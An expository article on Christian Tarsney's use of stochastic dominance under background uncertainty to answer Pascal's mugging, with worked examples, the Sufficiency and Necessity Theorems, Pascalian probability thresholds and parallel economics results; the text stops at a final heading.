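# Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty: Christian Tarsney's answer to Pascal's mugging

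## Pascal's mugging, expected value and stochastic dominance

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how one ought to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The usual advice is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and taking the option with the largest sum. This works well for ordinary bets, but it also implies that someone who follows it should hand their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, even if they are almost certain the promise is false.

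In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney answers the puzzle with a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance, and the observation that people are very unsure how much value the world contains independently of what they do. Tarsney first posted the paper in July 2018, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued it as a working paper in 2020. Tarsney's CV lists a later paper with the same central claim, "Expected Value, to a Point", as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

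### The mugger's offer

The standard version of the case is Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Bostrom credits the name to a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the dialogue, a mugger demands the wallet of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, but has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over the wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its contents tomorrow, or ten times its contents if double is too little. Pascal declines. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, he guesses 1 in 1,000, and the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents.

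Pascal has a good reply. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. His credence (his degree of belief) falls enough as the promise grows that the deal stays bad.

The mugger then offers days of happy life instead of money. Pascal counts 2,000 such days as twice as good as 1,000, sets no ceiling on their value and has no aversion to risk. The mugger says he has magical powers and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected gain of 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100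 days in exchange for one. Pascal wonders whether the trick lies in some confusion about infinity, as critics have said of his own Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs every earthly concern. The mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite, and Pascal hands over the money.

Pascal is vulnerable because he gives the same probability to every promise, however large. Suppose instead that his credence depends on the size of the promise, and let p(N) be his credence that he will really receive N days. Paying has the higher expected value whenever N × p(N) is greater than 1, the value of the wallet. To be safe from every possible offer, he needs p(N) to stay at or below 1/N for all N, so his credence has to fall at least as fast as the reward grows. A slower decline would not protect him. If his credence fell tenfold each time the promise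 grew a hundredfold, starting from 10^−16 at 10^16 days, then 10^18 days would be worth 10 in expectation and 10^20 days would be worth 100, so the mugger could succeed by promising more. Tarsney finds it rather implausible that one's credence should obey the 1/N limit, and it does look like a rule one would adopt in order to keep the wallet.

Pascal's mugging worries Tarsney partly because another person can exploit the agent at will. But the same arithmetic applies when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. If civilization could one day support 10^52 lives, an estimate Tarsney takes from Bostrom, then a project that raises the chance of that future by 10^−30 is worth 10^22 lives in expectation, more than any help one could give to people now. Tarsney does not think it irrational to back such a project, but he wants to vindicate the intuition that one may also decline. Expected-value maximization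 requires backing it.

### Two kinds of expected-value theory

Whether the maximizer really is stuck depends on where the values come from, and Tarsney separates two theories here.

*Primitive expectationalism* first assigns values to outcomes, for instance on ethical grounds, and then requires the agent to maximize expected value. If every life counts the same, it is natural to make value proportional to lives saved, and the theory then ranks gambles by the expected number of lives saved. If value also has no upper limit, the theory implies fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some good so great that a chance of it at that probability is better. This follows because a sure good worth d has a lower expected value than a probability p of a good worth more than d/p, and a good worth that much is always possible if value is unlimited.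 Total welfare has no upper limit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, because there is no limit to how many beings with welfare the world might contain.

The traditional argument for primitive expectationalism is that, over an endless series of independent gambles, maximizing expected value is almost certain to do better than any given rival policy. But nobody faces an endless series of gambles, and Tarsney reports that philosophers generally think the argument fails.

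*Axiomatic expectationalism* starts with an agent's preferences and derives utilities from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain rules of coherence, then outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These numbers only represent the preferences. They need not be proportional to lives saved or any other quantity, and the rules allow any function that increases with the number of lives saved.

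This freedom lets the agent refuse the mugger. Let the utility of N happy days, or N lives, be 1 − 2^−N. It always rises with N but never reaches 1, so a 10^−16 chance of any reward is worth less than 10^−16, while a single day for sure is worth 0.5. Now give the same agent a choice between saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 and saving 10 lives with probability 0.51. The first option saves 500 lives in expectation and the second saves 5.1, but their expected utilities are about 0.500 and 0.5095, so the agent chooses the second. The axioms allow this. They also allow the opposite excess, an agent who passes up 1,000 lives for sure in favor of a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001, as long as the utility of 1,001 lives is more than 100 times the utility of 1,000.

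One can reply that how much risk to take with other people's lives is a question for ethics, not decision theory. Tarsney does not much mind which field answers it, as long as one of them does. A full theory of choice should imply that we ought to go for the 1,000 lives. Primitive expectationalism implies this, but it rests on a dubious argument and also requires unreasonable gambles. The axiomatic theory leaves the choice of which gambles to accept up to the agent.

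### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everybody accepts. An option's *prospect* is its probability distribution over outcomes. Option A stochastically dominates option B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some level A is more likely.

Tarsney illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets on one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $0, and both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1. But the Tails ticket also has a 0.5 chance of paying at least $2, while the Heads ticket has no chance of doing so. The Tails ticket therefore stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads.

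Under the *dominance requirement*, one may not choose a stochastically dominated option. The main argument for it relies on rearranging payoffs between equally probable states. Suppose the Tails ticket instead paid $2 on heads and nothing on tails. Its prospect would be unchanged, because heads and tails are equally likely. The new ticket beats the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads and ties with it if the coin lands tails, and nobody should turn down an option that is never worse and sometimes better. If only the prospect matters to whether a choice is permissible, nobody should turn down the original Tails ticket for the Heads ticket either. For more complicated gambles, one first divides the possible states into smaller ones of equal probability and then rearranges the payoffs between those.

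The argument depends mainly on the premise that only the prospect matters. Someone attached to heads might prefer winning nothing on a Heads ticket to winning nothing on a Tails ticket. Tarsney replies that the values of the outcomes should then include the attachment, and once they do, the Tails ticket no longer dominates. A less formal argument is that however good a dominated option might turn out to be, the option that dominates it is at least as likely to turn out that good. The main rivals of expected utility theory, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version, drop one or more of the usual axioms, but even they keep the stochastic dominance requirement.

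The few disputes concern unusual cases. Teddy Seidenfeld and co-authors, and later Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, challenge the requirement for gambles without a finite expectation. One such gamble is the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize starts at 2 and doubles each time a fair coin lands tails before its first heads, so that the expected prize is infinite. Lauwers and Vallentyne take two such games, linked so that each pays its minimum exactly when the other does not, and a third lottery slightly better than either. The average of the two games is never worse than the third lottery and sometimes better, so the requirement ranks the average above both games, which they find absurd. Tarsney thinks they are generalizing too hastily from finite cases. The average pays 3, 5, 9 and so on with the original probabilities, which is the St. Petersburg game plus 1. Adam Bales and co-authors,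 and Miriam Schoenfield, object to the requirement when goods cannot be compared. Suppose a coin decides which of two incomparable prizes you get, and a rival option offers slightly improved versions of both, but on the opposite sides of the coin. However the coin lands, the improved prize is not better than the one you would have had, so they deny that you must switch. Tarsney answers that how we sort possible histories into "states" should not affect what one ought to do. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, criticizes the definition itself. One café offers good coffee and quiet with probability 2/3 and otherwise neither; another offers both a third of the time, only coffee a third of the time and only quiet a third of the time. By the usual definition the first dominates, though it is the worse choice if getting neither is bad enough, and it is sometimes worse however the states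 are rearranged. Russell's revised definition requires some way of pairing off the outcomes of two options so that one never does worse than the other. When real numbers represent the values of outcomes, as they do in Tarsney's theorems, the two definitions agree.

### From a requirement to a theory

Tarsney goes further than the dominance requirement with the *dominance theory*, which holds that an option is rationally permissible under uncertainty if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. He calls the view radically revisionary and knows of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski.

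Taken alone, the theory rules out very little. For example, it permits an agent to choose a coin flip between losing nothing and losing 10^20 over a sure loss of 10. The coin flip has an expected loss of 5 × 10^19, and most people would call choosing it mad. The sure loss does not dominate it, however, because the coin flip has a 0.5 chance of losing nothing and the sure loss has none. The theory also permits the agent to choose a 0.51 probability of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000.

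Axiomatic expectationalism is no stricter than stochastic dominance about a single choice between two options. As Tarsney notes, an agent can obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and prefer one option to another in every case except where the other dominates it. If the three outcomes above have utilities of 0 (no loss), −1 (a loss of 10) and −1.5 (a loss of 10^20), the coin flip comes out ahead, with an expected utility of −0.75 against −1. The axioms add consistency from one choice to the next. But permitting the coin flip is still a fault in both theories, and primitive expectationalism does not have it. Tarsney responds that real agents are always uncertain about the rest of the world, and that this uncertainty narrows what stochastic dominance permits to something close to maximizing expected value in ordinary cases, while leaving agents free to refuse the mugger. This will not satisfy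 someone who thinks the coin flip would be wrong even without that uncertainty.

How much of the theory one needs depends on its purpose, and Tarsney considers three uses. One is that it could serve as a decision theory for consequentialists who judge an option by the total value of the resulting world, since they have strong reason to be uncertain about that total. Even people who accept only the theory's dominance requirement, and combine it with other principles, gain a new argument for maximizing expected lives in most ordinary choices.

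Alternatively, one can keep the standard axioms and treat the results as an addition to them. The axioms already imply the dominance requirement, and the results add that agents are uncertain about the background. With this uncertainty included, utility functions that evaluate a gamble very differently in isolation evaluate it much more similarly. An agent whose utility has a suitable upper bound can refuse the mugger, but one whose utility is proportional to value still has to pay.

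Tarsney favors, or at least takes seriously, replacing expected-value theory altogether with stochastic dominance. The dominance theory rests on weaker premises, and it can rank options when expected value can't. Suppose one option offers a 1 percent chance of an infinite reward and another offers a 10 percent chance, with a reward of 10 otherwise in both cases. Both have infinite expected value, so someone maximizing expected value has no reason to prefer either, while dominance requires choosing the 10 percent chance. Dominance also works when outcomes can be ranked but have no numerical values.

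Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, accepts the use of dominance in these last cases but calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely. Sempere would keep expected value and turn to dominance only where expected values stop being informative, for example to choose between two St. Petersburg games when one pays double the other. Sempere mistakenly takes Tarsney to hold that the merit of a choice is undefined when neither option dominates, but under the dominance theory both options are then permissible. Sempere's own proposal is still a reasonable way to handle infinite expectations, but it doesn't help Pascal. Every quantity in the mugger's offer is finite, so the expected values are informative, dominance is never used, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

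## How background uncertainty makes the better bet dominant

Stochastic dominance requires much more of an agent once we include the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. Tarsney gives the example of a young person who is choosing a fund for her retirement savings and cares only about her net worth when she retires. The future value of her shares in the fund is the *simple payoff*, the value that the chosen option itself yields. The future value of her other assets is the *background payoff*, which she gets whichever fund she picks. Her net worth will be the sum of the two, and she is uncertain about both.

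In the ethical cases, the simple payoff might be the number of lives an action saves, and the background payoff is the value of everything else in the world. Tarsney measures both in life equivalents, each equal to the value of saving one typical happy human life.

Tarsney makes two formal assumptions. The first is that an outcome's overall payoff is the sum of its simple payoff and its background payoff. The second is independence, meaning that the probability of any given background payoff is the same whichever option the agent takes and whatever simple payoff follows. The retirement example fits the second assumption only loosely, since a market crash would probably lower the value of both the fund and her other shares.

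Additivity requires only that we can assign numbers to simple and background payoffs so that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its numbers have at least as large a sum. The main condition is that when two outcomes share one kind of payoff, their ranking depends only on the other kind. Ranking outcomes by average welfare violates this condition, because whether an extra person raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is.

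Let β be the probability density of the background payoff, so that the area under β over some stretch is the probability that the background payoff falls there. This area is the stretch's "mass". An option with simple payoffs v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … then has an overall prospect with density

p₁β(x − v₁) + p₂β(x − v₂) + …

Each simple payoff contributes one copy of β, shifted by the size of the payoff and scaled down to its probability.

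The forum post *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* gives a simplified example. Safe makes one person happier for certain, and Risky has a 10 percent chance of making 20 people happier. Neither dominates the other. Now suppose a random whole number from 1 to 19 is subtracted from the result, whichever option you chose. Safe can no longer end above zero, but Risky still does so 10 percent of the time. Risky is also more likely to end above −1, with a probability of 10 percent compared with about 5 percent (1/19) for Safe. Safe keeps an advantage only at the lower end, because it never ends below −18, while Risky has about a 5 percent chance (0.9 × 1/19) of ending at −19. To remove this advantage too, the number subtracted must have no upper limit, and its distribution must have the right shape.

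### The Basic Gamble

Tarsney's main example compares doing nothing with the *Basic Gamble*, which saves two lives with probability 0.5 and causes one death with probability 0.5. The gamble has an expected value of half a life saved. In isolation, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to yield a payoff of at least 2 and doing nothing is more likely to yield a payoff of at least 0.

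With a background, the agent has to compare the two options' probabilities of reaching each overall total x. The gamble helps if the background payoff lies between x − 2 and x and the gamble succeeds, since the two lives saved raise the total to x or above. It hurts if the background payoff lies between x and x + 1 and the gamble fails, since the death lowers the total below x. Success and failure both have probability 0.5, so these probabilities cancel out of the comparison. The gamble dominates if, for every x, the background distribution β has more mass on [x − 2, x] than on [x, x + 1].

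The first stretch is twice as long as the second. If β has a single peak, the condition holds easily above the peak, where β is falling and so is higher on the longer stretch. Below the peak, β is rising, so it is higher on the shorter stretch, which could then have more mass. This can't happen if β never changes by more than a factor of 2 within a distance of 3, because β everywhere on the longer stretch is then at least half its value anywhere on the shorter one, and the longer stretch is twice as wide.

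### Why the tails matter

Whether β meets this condition far below its peak depends on how fast it falls off. A Laplace distribution has density β(x) = (1/(2ρ))e^(−|x|/ρ), which falls exponentially on both sides of the center, and the scale ρ sets how spread out it is. Anywhere in the left tail, moving one unit toward the center multiplies the density by the same factor, e^(1/ρ), so the comparison between the two stretches has the same result however far down they are. If ρ is above about 2.08 life equivalents, the Basic Gamble meets the condition and dominates doing nothing.

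If the background distribution is normal (a bell curve), the condition for dominance always fails at some level. At a distance t below the center, moving one unit toward the center multiplies the density by about e^(t/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation, and this factor grows without limit as t does. Suppose 95 percent of the distribution lies within 500 life equivalents of the center, so that σ is about 255. The shorter stretch then begins to have more mass about 31,300 life equivalents below the center. The probability of a background payoff that low is less than 10^−3,000, but the gamble still does not dominate, because dominance has to hold at every level.

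A larger σ only moves the failure further out. If one option dominates another, every agent whose utility rises with the overall payoff should prefer it, provided the expected utilities are finite. A single such agent who prefers to do nothing therefore rules out dominance. Consider an extremely cautious agent whose utility for a total of x is −e^(−x). Doing nothing is worth −1 to this agent, and the Basic Gamble is worth about −1.43. An independent normal background multiplies both figures by the same finite, positive number, so the agent still declines the gamble, whatever σ is. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that heavy tails make that number infinite. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent's preference no longer counts against dominance. In the paper's earlier version, Mu and colleagues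 conclude that thin-tailed backgrounds can't make every agent whose utility rises with the payoff accept the gamble.

Tarsney's condition of *large tails* requires the ratio |β′(x)|/β(x), which measures how steeply β changes relative to its height, to have a finite upper bound. This excludes the normal distribution. For the Laplace distribution, the ratio is 1/ρ everywhere except at the peak, and no distribution that meets the condition can have tails much lighter than the Laplace distribution's. The condition applies to the middle of the distribution as well as the tails, but Tarsney reports that every common family of distributions either meets both this condition and the simpler requirement of exponential or heavier tails, or meets neither. Whether a real person's uncertainty about the world has large tails is a separate question.

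### The Sufficiency Theorem

The argument about the Basic Gamble extends to any two options with finitely many simple payoffs. For options A and B, let

Δ(x) = Pr(A's simple payoff ≥ x) − Pr(B's simple payoff ≥ x).

Where Δ is positive, A is more likely than B to reach x, and where it is negative, B is more likely. The total area where Δ is positive is U, the expected upside of choosing A over B, and the total area where it is negative is D, the expected downside. U − D equals A's expected value minus B's.

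Now let L be the distance between the lowest and highest simple payoffs at which the options differ, and let *rate* be the largest ratio between the values of β at any two points no more than L apart. The *Sufficiency Theorem* is that A stochastically dominates B if

U / D > rate.

The better bet is stochastically dominant if the ratio of expected upside to expected downside is greater than the largest factor by which the background density varies over the range of simple payoffs.

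With a background payoff of y, an option reaches an overall level v if its simple payoff is at least v − y. A's advantage over B at level v is therefore the average of Δ(v − y) over all background payoffs y, weighted by β(y). Δ(v − y) is zero outside a stretch of background payoffs of length L. If m is the lowest value of β on that stretch, the highest is at most rate × m. The positive part of the average is then at least m × U, and the negative part is at most rate × m × D. So if U is greater than rate × D, A is more likely than B to reach v. This holds for every v, so A dominates B.

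Stretching β by a factor s represents greater uncertainty. It makes the distribution s times as wide and correspondingly lower without changing its shape. If |β′|/β was at most r before, it is at most r/s afterwards, and the density can vary over a distance L by a factor of at most e^(rL/s). As s grows, this factor approaches 1. Whenever A has the higher expected value, U/D is greater than 1, so by the theorem, enough stretching will make A dominant. The amount needed depends on the pair of options, and at any given s some pairs still have no dominant option, either because their expected values are very close or because their payoffs lie very far apart.

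### How close dominance comes to expected value

To show how little background uncertainty the result needs, Tarsney models it as a Laplace distribution with 95 percent of its mass within 500 life equivalents of the center, which gives a scale of about 166.9. Tarsney regards this as implausibly little uncertainty for someone who cares about the total value of the world.

Suppose an action has a 0.5 chance of causing one death, a chance p of saving two lives, and otherwise no effect. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. An agent who follows the dominance theory can refuse the action despite its higher expected value only when p is between these two numbers, where the expected gain is less than 0.005 of a life.

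The Sufficiency Theorem by itself gives a slightly weaker result. U = 2p and D = 0.5, so the ratio is 4p. The payoffs are 3 apart, and over that distance the background density varies by a factor of at most e^(3/166.9), or about 1.018, so the theorem guarantees dominance when p is above about 0.2545. The result is weaker because the proof assumes β is at its lowest wherever the action helps and at its highest wherever it hurts, while the real density changes gradually.

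When Tarsney tries a Cauchy distribution with the same 95 percent range, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.25969, even though the Cauchy's tails are much heavier than exponential. The steepest part of the distribution sets the threshold, and a Cauchy distribution with this range has a narrower middle, with a scale of only about 39, and falls away from its peak more steeply than the Laplace distribution does. Tails heavier than exponential therefore bring no further benefit here.

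The modest Laplace background also changes the verdict on two choices that the dominance theory permits in isolation. One was to take a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. The first option is 0.01 more likely to save at least one life, and it keeps this advantage over a payoff range of 10, so the second option has a downside of 0.1. The second option is ahead by 0.5 from 10 to 1,000, so its upside is 495. The ratio of upside to downside is 4,950, which exceeds the factor of at most 400 by which the background density varies over a range of 1,000. Trying to save the 1,000 therefore dominates, and the agent must choose it.

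The other was to reject a sure loss of 10 in favor of a coin flip between losing nothing and losing 10^20. The payoffs are too far apart for the Sufficiency Theorem to help, but one can compare the options directly. For any total payoff v, only the coin flip reaches v if the coin comes up well and the background payoff is between v and v + 10, while only the sure loss reaches v if the coin comes up badly and the background payoff is between v + 10 and v + 10^20. Under the Laplace background, the payoff is always at least 16 times as likely to fall in the second range as in the first. The sure loss therefore dominates, and the coin flip is no longer permissible under the theory.

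### Parallel results in economics

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz found the same effect independently. In *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), they proved that if one gamble has a higher finite expectation than another, some independent background makes it dominant. They also proved the converse, that no independent background can make a gamble dominant unless it has the higher expectation, so background uncertainty can only push an agent toward the option with the higher expected value.

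Pomatto and colleagues' theorem covers more gambles than Tarsney's, including gambles with no upper or lower limit, but its background is chosen to suit the two gambles being compared. Tarsney starts with a background the agent already has and gives a test for which options dominate under it. A decision theory needs Tarsney's kind of result, since agents can't choose what to be uncertain about. Pomatto and colleagues come closer to it for gambles within fixed limits, where a single background makes the gamble with the higher expectation dominant in every pair whose expectations differ by at least a set amount. For lotteries that pay between −$10 and $10 and differ by at least $1 in expectation, a background with a standard deviation of $3,000 is enough.

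The background they construct is also almost normal. It consists of normal noise plus, with a small probability, extra terms that thicken the tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, about 99 percent of the weight can be on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500. Without the remaining 1 percent or so, there would be no dominance, so the result depends heavily on the agent's beliefs about extreme and improbable cases.

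Pomatto and colleagues also note that independent background uncertainty never undoes dominance. If A dominates B, adding the same fixed amount to both preserves that dominance, and so does averaging over many possible amounts. So once an agent has enough large-tailed uncertainty for A to dominate B, the agent must still reject B after adding any further independent uncertainty, normal or otherwise.

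In later work with Xiaosheng Mu, published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the economists ask how much background uncertainty people need for small bets to become dominant. They find that for an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, a standard deviation of about $156 is enough if the background is Laplace, and about $200 if it is logistic, another distribution with exponential tails. A normal background also works if the person's wealth cannot fall below some floor, because the far left tail then no longer matters. With a mean of $100,000 and a floor of zero, a standard deviation of about $3,300 is enough.

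These are small amounts compared with the risks many people already bear. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over one day. Yet people often refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a U.S. bank, with a median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 percent turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. They conclude that people who refuse despite large background risk either violate stochastic dominance or consider the bet separately from their other risks. The survey suggests that few people now reason as Tarsney recommends, but it does not refute his claim, which is about what people ought to do.

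The later paper also gives an exact condition for when a background is large enough. The riskiness of a gamble with simple payoff X is the positive number R for which the expectation of e^(−X/R) equals 1. The size S of the background is 1 divided by the steepest relative rise in its density. For a Laplace distribution, S is the scale. If the gamble has a positive expectation and R is no greater than S, accepting it dominates declining it. Only the background's left tail matters here, but in a choice between two gambles both of its tails have to be heavy.

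For the action that might save two lives or cause one death, this condition gives Tarsney's threshold of 0.25226. It also shows how large the stakes can get before dominance fails. With the same scale of 166.9, an even chance of saving 160 lives or causing 80 deaths has a riskiness of about 166.2, so it still dominates doing nothing. With 162 lives and 81 deaths, the riskiness is about 168.3, and the agent may decline even though the expected gain has risen from 40 lives to 40.5. Doubling the background's scale would double the stakes at which the agent may decline.

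## The probability below which one may refuse the mugger

A mugger offers a tiny probability of an enormous prize. To show how this affects dominance, Tarsney changes one number in the action that might save two lives. The new action has a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving 2,000 lives, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing if p is above 0.00025. But under the same modest Laplace background as before, it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030047, which is twelve times as high. An agent who follows the dominance theory can therefore refuse an expected gain of up to 5.5 lives, compared with 0.005 of a life with the original action.

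Increasing the number of lives the action could save, even to infinity, would lower the threshold by less than one part in 100,000.

### The Necessity Theorem

Let Δ(x) again be A's probability of a simple payoff of at least x, minus B's. Let Δ⁻(x) be the size of B's advantage where B is ahead, and zero elsewhere. Tarsney's *Necessity Theorem* is that A stochastically dominates B only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫ Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy,

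where each maximum is over all values of x. The left side is the most that A adds to the probability of reaching any level of simple payoff. The right side is the most that A's downside takes away from the probability of reaching any level of overall payoff.

A's net advantage at an overall level is a gain minus a loss. The gain is an average of Δ's positive part, weighted by the background probabilities, so it cannot exceed the maximum of Δ. If the loss at some level is as large as that maximum, the gain there cannot outweigh it, and A does not dominate.

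The Basic Gamble saves two lives or causes one death with equal probability. If we multiply the lives saved by c and divide their probability by c, the expected gain stays at half a life, but the left side of the condition becomes 0.5/c. The right side depends only on the possible death and the background, so it stays at about 0.0015. Once c reaches 335, the gamble offers a 0.15 percent chance of saving 670 lives, and the theorem rules out dominance. Dominance actually ends sooner, when c is about 133. This is possible because the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient.

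Greater background uncertainty lowers the probability below which one may refuse the mugger, because it spreads the mass of the background distribution more thinly. The threshold never reaches zero, so a small enough probability still permits refusal.

### The Pascalian threshold

The mugger's victim chooses between a sure payoff s, the value of the wallet, and a long shot that yields a prize a with probability p and nothing otherwise. Consider any overall level v. Only the long shot reaches v if the prize arrives and the background payoff is between v − a and v − s. Only the sure payoff reaches v if the prize does not arrive and the background payoff is between v − s and v. Comparing the two probabilities and rearranging, the long shot is at least as likely to reach v if

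p × (mass between v − a and v) ≥ (mass between v − s and v).

So p has to be at least as large as the fraction of the longer stretch's mass that lies within s of its upper end. Under a Laplace background of scale ρ, this fraction is largest when v is at or below the center, and it is the same at all those levels. The long shot therefore dominates if and only if

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

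If the prize is much larger than ρ, the denominator is practically 1. If the sure payoff s is much smaller than ρ, the numerator is close to s/ρ. The Pascalian threshold, the probability below which no prize is large enough to make the long shot dominant, is therefore about s/ρ. Since the interquartile range of a Laplace distribution is about 1.39 times its scale ρ, this threshold is about 1.39 times s divided by the interquartile range.

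Tarsney uses a simpler approximation, s divided by the interquartile range, which is meant to hold for backgrounds of various shapes. It gives the right order of magnitude but is somewhat low for the Laplace and Cauchy distributions; the exact threshold for the Cauchy is about 1.45 times as large. The approximation comes from the Necessity Theorem, which by itself rules out dominance under a Laplace background only for probabilities below 0.69 times s divided by the interquartile range, half the exact threshold. The theorem's bound is low because it counts every win as lifting the total past v, though a win makes no difference when the background payoff is already above v.

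The table gives the exact Laplace thresholds for a huge prize, counting one life as 30,000 happy days. Tarsney thinks anyone who cares about the total value of the world should have an interquartile range of at least about 10^9 life equivalents, and perhaps a much larger one.

| Sure payoff | Threshold if the interquartile range is 10^9 | Threshold if it is 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| One happy day | 4.6 × 10^−14 | 4.6 × 10^−25 |
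| A wallet worth 0.01 life equivalents | 1.4 × 10^−11 | 1.4 × 10^−22 |
| 10 lives | 1.4 × 10^−8 | 1.4 × 10^−19 |
| 100 lives | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 1.4 × 10^−18 |

A threat works the same way as a promise. Suppose the mugger says he will cause a loss of a unless he gets the wallet, and the agent has credence p in this. Paying is a sure loss of s, and refusing risks a loss of a. The comparison at each level is the mirror image of the earlier one, with the stretches running upward from v instead of downward, so the threshold is the same if the background is symmetric. If the background is lopsided, the two thresholds can differ, because the threshold depends mainly on the background's left side for promises and on its right side for threats.

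Philosophers have long suggested that one may ignore very small probabilities. The Pascalian threshold resembles that idea, but Tarsney points out that it is not a general cutoff. The threshold rises with the value of the sure payoff and falls as background uncertainty widens. It also applies to the total probability of a set of outcomes, so describing one outcome as many less probable ones makes no difference.

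The formula also sets a minimum that an agent must be willing to give up for Pascal's Wager. If the Wager gives a 0.01 chance of an infinite reward and the background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000, the agent must accept any sure loss up to slightly more than 10 to take it. If the loss is larger, the agent may accept or decline the Wager, while someone maximizing expected value would have to accept it at any finite loss. Tarsney shows that the St. Petersburg game has such a minimum too.

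### What Pascal may do

In Bostrom's dialogue, the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and his credence that the mugger will deliver is 10^−16. With an interquartile range of 10^9, that credence is far below the threshold of 4.6 × 10^−14, so he may keep his wallet whatever the mugger promises. But if the interquartile range is above about 4.6 × 10^11, the threshold drops below 10^−16. Accepting the mugger's offer of 10^18 happy days then dominates keeping the wallet, so the dominance theory requires Pascal to pay, as expected value does.

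Tarsney argues that the theory requires much less of an agent's credences than the 1/N limit that protects someone maximizing expected value. On his account, the credence only has to fall, at whatever rate, to some level below the threshold, and it need not approach zero.

This holds for promises much larger than the scale of the background, but not for smaller ones. Suppose the wallet is worth 0.01 life equivalents and the background has an interquartile range of 10^9. If the mugger promises to save a million lives, paying becomes dominant at a credence of about 10^−8, which is almost exactly where its expected value becomes higher. An agent with a credence of 10^−7 in that promise would have to pay, even if their credence in some larger promise would fall below the threshold, so the mugger could succeed by promising only a million lives. To avoid this, the agent's credence has to fall roughly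 in inverse proportion to the size of the promise until the promise reaches about a billion lives, after which the credence can level off.

The theory also permits Pascal to pay. Tarsney accepts this, at least when paying has the higher expected value, since the aim was to make refusal optional. But the theory can also permit paying when it has the lower expected value. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10^12 lives and the agent's credence is 10^−20. Paying then saves 10^−8 of a life in expectation, a millionth of what the wallet is worth. Keeping the wallet still doesn't dominate, because paying gives the agent a better chance of reaching some extremely high totals. With a Laplace background and an interquartile range of 10^9, the theory forbids paying only if the credence is below about 10^−613, so anyone who thinks paying is foolish at higher credences needs a different reason.

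### Long shots one must still take

Tarsney applies the threshold to a choice between using resources to save 100 lives for certain and using the same resources to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe by 10^−9. The reduction makes it slightly more likely that 10^52 future lives will exist. If the interquartile range of the background uncertainty is well above 10^11, reducing the risk is likely to stochastically dominate saving the 100 lives. The exact cutoff under the Laplace formula is about 1.4 × 10^11. Tarsney finds uncertainty that wide quite plausible.

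If the same resources could reduce the risk by only 10^−30, expected value would still favor reducing the risk, but dominance would require an interquartile range of about 10^32. There is therefore a better case that one may save the 100 people. The number of future lives barely affects either result, as long as it is far larger than the interquartile range.

Some of the long shots that remain mandatory look fanatical. With an interquartile range of 10^9, an agent must give up a certainty of saving ten people for a one-in-50-million chance of saving a billion. Tarsney expects this to trouble people more than the possibility that dominance requires too little.

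The background uncertainty that makes ordinary good bets mandatory also lowers the threshold probability below which an agent may refuse the mugger. Fairly modest uncertainty is enough for the ordinary bets. With an interquartile range of 10^8, a bet whose payoffs are up to a million lives apart is dominant by the Sufficiency Theorem if its upside exceeds its downside by 1.4 percent. Widening the range to 10^20 would add very little to this, but it would divide the threshold for any given sure payoff by 10^12. An agent can't just choose the more convenient range, though, because its width should reflect the evidence about how much value the world contains.

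Tarsney replies that if a long shot is dominant, we have a much better argument for taking it than its expected value. The case for rejecting dominated options is stronger than our intuitions about strange gambles, so we should give up the intuitions. This is a good reply to someone who accepts Tarsney's description of the background. But the argument for the long shot also depends on that description, which the case for the dominance requirement does not support. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can keep the requirement and doubt the description.

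### Permitting refusal and requiring it

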